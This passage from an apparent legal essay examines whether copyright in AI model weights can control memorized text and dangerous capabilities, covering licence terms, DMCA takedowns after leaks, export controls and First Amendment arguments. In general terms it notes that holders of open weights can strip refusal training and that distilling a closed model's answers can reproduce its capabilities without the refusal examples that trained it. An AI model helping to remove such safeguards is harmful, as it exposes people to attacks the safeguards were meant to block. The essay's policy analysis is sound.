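The claim over the novel does not depend on any of this. Light fine-tuning on school lessons would probably leave the book in the weights, so the company copied it when it downloaded Llama, when it saved SchoolMate and when it uploaded the file. It can argue fair use, since a tutor that explains fractions has nothing to do with the novel. But it knowingly published a file from which others can get the whole text, with no filter to stop them. An American court that rejected the defence could award up to $150,000 for the novel, however many schools had downloaded the model. *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which Llama also reproduces, could bring a second award in the United States but not in Germany, where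 Orwell's copyright expired at the end of 2020.

The company could reduce both risks by releasing its work in a different form.

| What the company does | Meta's position, if copyright covers weights | The position of the novel's owner, if the model contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes the full checkpoint | Strong claim, since the file repeats nearly all of Llama | Claims for reproduction and distribution, and no way to recall the copies |
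| Publishes only an adapter | Weak claim over the adapter; the company still needs permission for its own copy of Llama | The adapter does not contain the novel, but the company's own copy of Llama does |
| Keeps the model on its server and sells tutoring | The company needs permission for the server copy | Claim for reproduction, but the company can filter the output and replace the model |

For a small company that wants to share its work, releasing only the adapter is the best choice. Schools would download Llama from Meta and add SchoolMate's adapter, about 100 megabytes, so Meta would still be the one distributing the novel. The company should still check that its adapter does not make the novel easier to extract, especially if the lessons include long passages from fiction.

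## Can copyright help to control dangerous capabilities?

If the developer of an open-weight model owned a copyright in the weights, it could license them on condition that nobody use them for hacking. It could then try to sue a criminal who downloaded the model and used it to break into a hospital's computers. Many developers publish such terms, but none appears to have gone to court to enforce them, and a suit against the hacker would probably fail for several reasons.

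### Licence terms against harmful use

OpenRAIL, a family of "open and responsible AI" licences, lets anyone download a model but forbids certain uses. The version released with Stable Diffusion in 2022 forbids using the model to give medical advice. Most large developers also publish an acceptable use policy. According to Henderson and Lemley, these policies commonly ban violence, impersonation, election interference and content that harms minors.

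Companies have cited these terms when governments have asked about safety. In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US agency, asked whether open models could harm people's rights and safety. Meta answered that its Llama 2 policy prohibits "specific high risk use cases". In its report, the NTIA raised the option of having an agency approve model licences before developers release weights.

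A closed-weight provider does not need copyright to enforce its policy, because it can close accounts. In January 2024, OpenAI banned a developer who had built a chatbot imitating presidential candidate Dean Phillips for a group that supported him.

There is almost no record of developers enforcing the terms of open models. People have used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people without their consent, which the model's terms prohibit. Henderson and Lemley consider this a perfect test case, yet no developer sued. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images under California's unfair competition statute. The city did not have to own the model or show that anyone had agreed to a licence.

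Some companies do not use technical measures to enforce their terms either. Henderson and Lemley found that models readily answered medical, legal and financial questions even though the providers' policies restricted such advice.

California has backed some licence terms with a statute. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers to put hidden markers in AI-generated images, video and audio, and to require by contract that licensees keep the marking feature. A provider that learns that a licensee has disabled the feature must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley expect little from this, because people who never needed a licence can ignore losing it. I think they slightly underestimate it, because the duty to stop comes from the statute and so does not depend on whether anyone owns the weights. But the duty covers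 only licensees, and someone who got the weights from a third party may not be one.

### Taking down leaked files

Copyright should be most useful after a leak. Nobody who passes on a leaked file has a licence, and the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets an owner demand removal without first going to court.

Meta (2023) sent a takedown notice to GitHub, the main site for sharing code, on March 20, 2023, less than a month after it began giving the first LLaMA weights to approved researchers. The notice targeted llama-dl, a repository (a project folder) that helped people download the model. Meta's agent declared under penalty of perjury that it acted for the owner of a right "that is allegedly infringed", but Meta did not explain in the notice why weights would be a copyrighted work. Meta also alleged that most users' copies of the repository infringed, so GitHub applied the notice to all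 403 repositories in the network.

The notice came too late to contain the model. In *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), from Senator Josh Hawley's office, two senators complained that the full model had appeared online within days, available to anyone "without monitoring or oversight". Meta eventually gave up on its notices. To keep a contested file offline, it would have had to sue and prove that it owned the weights.

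Copyright claims are stronger for ordinary source code than for weights, but takedowns of source code have also had mixed results. In March 2025 GitHub applied a takedown notice from Anthropic (2025) to 438 repositories. A year later Anthropic accidentally published about 512,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming tool. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that outside developers had already reverse-engineered the tool, so the new information in the leak was Anthropic's plans for it. The files contained no weights, only the software that gives the model its instructions and tools.

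*The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that after the leak, GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of them legitimate copies of Anthropic's own public repository. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 copies of it, so GitHub could restore the rest. Meanwhile Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, used OpenAI's Codex to rewrite the core of Claude Code in another programming language overnight. His version, Claw-Code, received 100,000 bookmarks and was still online a month after the leak.

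Whether Claw-Code infringes is an open question. The programmers who rewrote OSCAR for Altai never saw the original code, while an AI tool working the night after a leak was probably less isolated from it. Jenkins thinks Claw-Code may be a derivative work. But Anthropic's claim has a weakness, because the company reportedly used Claude Code to write about 90 percent of Claude Code, and the parts without a human author would be free to copy.

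Speed is the main advantage of a takedown notice. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* gives users about one business day to fix a repository before GitHub disables it, while a court order would usually take longer. But such fast takedowns also affect people who did nothing wrong. According to figures Jenkins cites, 2,661 notices affected 47,288 repositories in 2025, or about 18 per notice.

Takedown notices might work better against a leak of a very large model. The leaked file containing Claude Code's source was about 60 megabytes, small enough for anyone to store and share. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up 1.56 terabytes, about 26,000 times as much, so fewer people could host it and the developer would have fewer sites to contact. But the state agencies and wealthy criminal groups best able to run such a model need only one copy, and they can get it by private transfer or from a site that ignores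 American notices.

### Why the suit against the attacker would fail

The hospital could not sue for copyright infringement, because US law lets only the owner of an exclusive right do so. The developer might prefer not to sue, because a lawsuit costs money and draws attention to what the model did, and the developer gains little from winning.

Many developers have also given up the claim in advance by releasing their weights under permissive licences, which do not limit what users do with them. For example, a criminal who downloads DeepSeek's R1 complies with its licence by keeping the copyright notice.

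Suppose a model's licence forbids hacking, and an attacker downloads the weights and uses them to hack. Copyright controls copying, and the licence allowed him to copy the weights by downloading them. Running the model also copies the weights into memory, but the Ninth Circuit's ruling on bots in *World of Warcraft* suggests that breaking a rule about use is still at most a breach of contract.

A developer that got past this obstacle would have to prove that it owned a copyright in the weights, and most scholars expect it to fail. Losing would hurt the developer beyond that case, because every other user would learn that copyright did not back the licence.

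The developer would also need to know whom to sue. A person who runs a downloaded model on his own machine leaves the developer no account records, and an attacker abroad may be out of reach even if the developer identifies him. Henderson and Lemley mention OpenAI's reports of foreign governments using its systems for disinformation. OpenAI could find and ban those users because they used its servers.

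Even if a court fully upheld copyright in a weight file, a rival could still train another model with the same skill, because skill at finding software flaws is function, which copyright does not protect. Claw-Code shows how quickly someone can reproduce what a program does when the design is known and an AI system writes the code. Training a new frontier model takes far more money and computing power, so copyright in weights would delay some users, but it would not stop a competent developer.

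Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't close this gap, because anyone who has the weights can remove such safeguards. Researchers are working on ways to make removal harder, but Henderson and Lemley know of none that reliably prevents it. They also doubt that removing safeguards counts as hacking under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because the developer has already given the user access to the entire model.

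### Side effects on what developers release

Authors' claims over memorized text also push developers to keep their weights private for reasons unrelated to danger. Lemley and Cooper think the legality of many language models may depend on when weights count as a copy.

The developer of a small model that writes bedtime stories and has memorized fifty registered novels could owe up to $7.5 million in statutory damages if its fair use defense failed. The developer of a model that is very good at attacking computer networks but was trained on licensed text would owe no copyright damages. Copyright would therefore discourage the release of the harmless model but not the dangerous one.

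Copyright becomes a weaker limit on open release as developers get better at removing duplicate text from training data or buy licences for books, and neither change makes a model less able to help an attacker. Someone who worries about open release might still welcome any limit on it.

A capability can spread even when a model's weights stay private. Someone who collects a closed model's programming answers can train a second model to write similar code, without collecting the examples that taught the original when to refuse. The original's other safeguards, such as software that screens requests, stay on the provider's servers. The second model has its own weights, so a copyright in the original's weights, even if valid, would not cover the second model's.

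### Laws aimed at the danger

Legislators can regulate harmful conduct directly, as Congress did for the images that Stable Diffusion's licence terms failed to stop. The Take It Down Act of 2025 made it a federal crime to publish intimate images of real people without their consent, including images made with AI. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. The crime does not depend on which model produced an image or what the model's licence said.

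Other statutes regulate developers. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious safety incidents to the state. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and the European Commission gained the power to fine them in August 2026. Open-source developers are exempt from some of the EU duties unless their model is powerful enough to count as a systemic risk.

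Both laws also address theft of weights. The EU requires adequate cybersecurity for the model and the equipment that holds it, and a Californian plan must explain how the company secures unreleased weights. These duties apply while the weights are still in a few places under one company's control, but a takedown notice applies only after they have leaked. California lets each company largely decide what its plan will contain, which weakens the duty. Neither duty helps once a developer has deliberately published the weights.

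The United States briefly had an export control on weights themselves. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to GAO, the congressional watchdog, the rule required licences to export advanced chips and the weights of the most advanced models. The control applied to closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, according to Faegre Drinker (2025), and it covered some weights produced abroad. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B, a little over a third of the threshold.

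The control covered only closed weights, so a developer could have escaped it by publishing its weights openly. It therefore addressed only selective transfer and theft.

In May 2025, the month when companies were due to start complying with the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department told its officials not to enforce it, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally repealed the rule on November 19, 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

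The November rule restricts access to computing power instead. Exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. To continue, data centres that already do so must obtain a licence within 90 days or face future export restrictions. The stated aim is to keep those companies from training and running advanced models remotely.

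Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish weights, and that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because a company needs a great deal of hardware to run a model of Kimi K3's size for many users, whereas the weights can cross a border in an afternoon. Chip controls are much weaker against a single attacker with a small model, who needs little hardware.

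Governments can also act against a particular model. In mid-2026 the Trump administration restricted Anthropic's latest Claude models for several weeks over cybersecurity concerns, then lifted the restrictions, according to ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026). The government could do this because Anthropic keeps the weights, and it could not have done the same with a model that people had already downloaded.

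### Is publishing weights a form of speech?

An American law that bans developers from publishing weights, or requires them to get a licence first, would face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In 2024 a group of civil-society organizations and academics, led by the Center for Democracy and Technology and Mozilla, warned the NTIA that export controls on publishing weights might be unconstitutional. They relied on cases about encryption.

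In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. Export rules required him to get the State Department's permission to share it, and the department refused. The Ninth Circuit ruled for him, reasoning that cryptographers use source code to express scientific ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court expressly did not decide whether this reasoning applied to object code. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government settled before the rehearing, so the ruling has no legal force. Other courts still took up its reasoning, including the Sixth Circuit in *Junger v. Daley* (2000).

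Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that these cases do not cover weights. People write source code partly for other people to read, whereas weights serve mainly to instruct a machine, and even an expert cannot read meaning from billions of numbers. He borrows an example from the law professor Orin Kerr, that the best way to learn how a padlock works is to take it apart. Every object conveys information about itself in this way, so if that made the padlock speech, everything would be speech.

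Rozenshtein considers the objection that weights resemble scientific data, which may be protected although nobody can read it unaided. He answers that weights are mainly used to make a computer do something. This is convincing for a commercial chatbot, but less so for a small model that a university publishes so that others can study how it memorizes text, because its main use is study. The Second Circuit's opinion in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), about a program that unlocked DVDs, is also somewhat broader than he describes, since it accepted that programs as well as source code can merit protection.

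He allows two exceptions. A restriction on weights that kept people from using models might violate the users' rights, as a ban on selling a video game would. Publishing weights might also be protected if someone did it mainly to protest AI regulation, though the government could still win by showing that the restriction serves an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and is no broader than necessary. Corley lost on similar grounds. The court treated the code as speech but still upheld the order against distributing it.

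This argument resembles the one over copyright in weights, because both depend on whether the numbers express something or only do something. But the answers could differ. Copyright covers object code, yet Rozenshtein thinks object code is not speech in itself. Copyright did not protect Selden's bookkeeping system, but a law against publishing a book about it would plainly restrict speech. A ruling that weights have no human author would also leave the free-speech question open, because the First Amendment protects people who publish facts, which have no author either.

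Developers may have to make arguments about their weights that fit together awkwardly. A company claiming copyright in its weights has to argue that they are its employees' expression, but when a novelist sues it for infringement, it usually describes them as statistical patterns. If the government then tried to stop the company from publishing the weights, it would want to argue that they are speech.

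Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, thinks it is unclear whether weights are speech but advises legislators to build First Amendment protections into any licensing system, which is a sensible precaution. The Supreme Court described such protections in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, where it required the censor to decide quickly, go to court itself and prove its case. For weights, a quick decision might be hard to combine with a careful safety evaluation.

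### Statutes or private enforcement?

Henderson and Lemley conclude that statutes, not "private fiat", should separate good uses of AI from bad ones. Companies write their terms alone, without answering to voters as legislators do. They also have more reason to enforce terms that protect their business than terms that protect the public.

Licence terms can also do harm. Llama 3.2's licence forbids users to remove safety measures and makes no exception for good-faith research. This may deter honest researchers from testing the safeguards without stopping criminals. Some use restrictions are also bad policy, and Henderson and Lemley give blanket bans on medical diagnosis as an example.

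They also distrust some statutes, and they think proposals to ban open models are against the public interest. Commercial motives can also shape safety legislation. Techdirt's *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), written while Washington was discussing limits on Chinese models, accused Anthropic of opposing a ban while seeking to outlaw everything that makes open models good. A company that sells access to closed models gains from rules that burden open ones, whether or not its safety argument is sound, but a bill at least gets public debate.

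Henderson and Lemley acknowledge one advantage of private enforcement. The First Amendment prevents American governments from banning most hate speech and much disinformation, but it does not prevent a company from prohibiting these uses of its model in its terms of use. If nobody can enforce those terms, these uses may face no legal limit.

This advantage matters least for the most dangerous capabilities, because governments can already constitutionally punish people who break into hospitals or build biological weapons. The advantage matters more for propaganda and harassment, but a closed-weight provider can already close the accounts of people who use its model for these purposes. Copyright could add control over people who run open models for lawful but objectionable purposes, but that control would also let companies decide which lawful opinions people may use a model to express.

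Henderson and Lemley suggest that courts enforce some narrow, specific terms against harmful use but not those that merely block competition. Terms can also influence careful businesses without a lawsuit, because their lawyers would rather comply than test the terms in court. But even an enforceable term binds only people who agreed to it, and the hospital's attacker could avoid agreeing by downloading the weights from somebody else.
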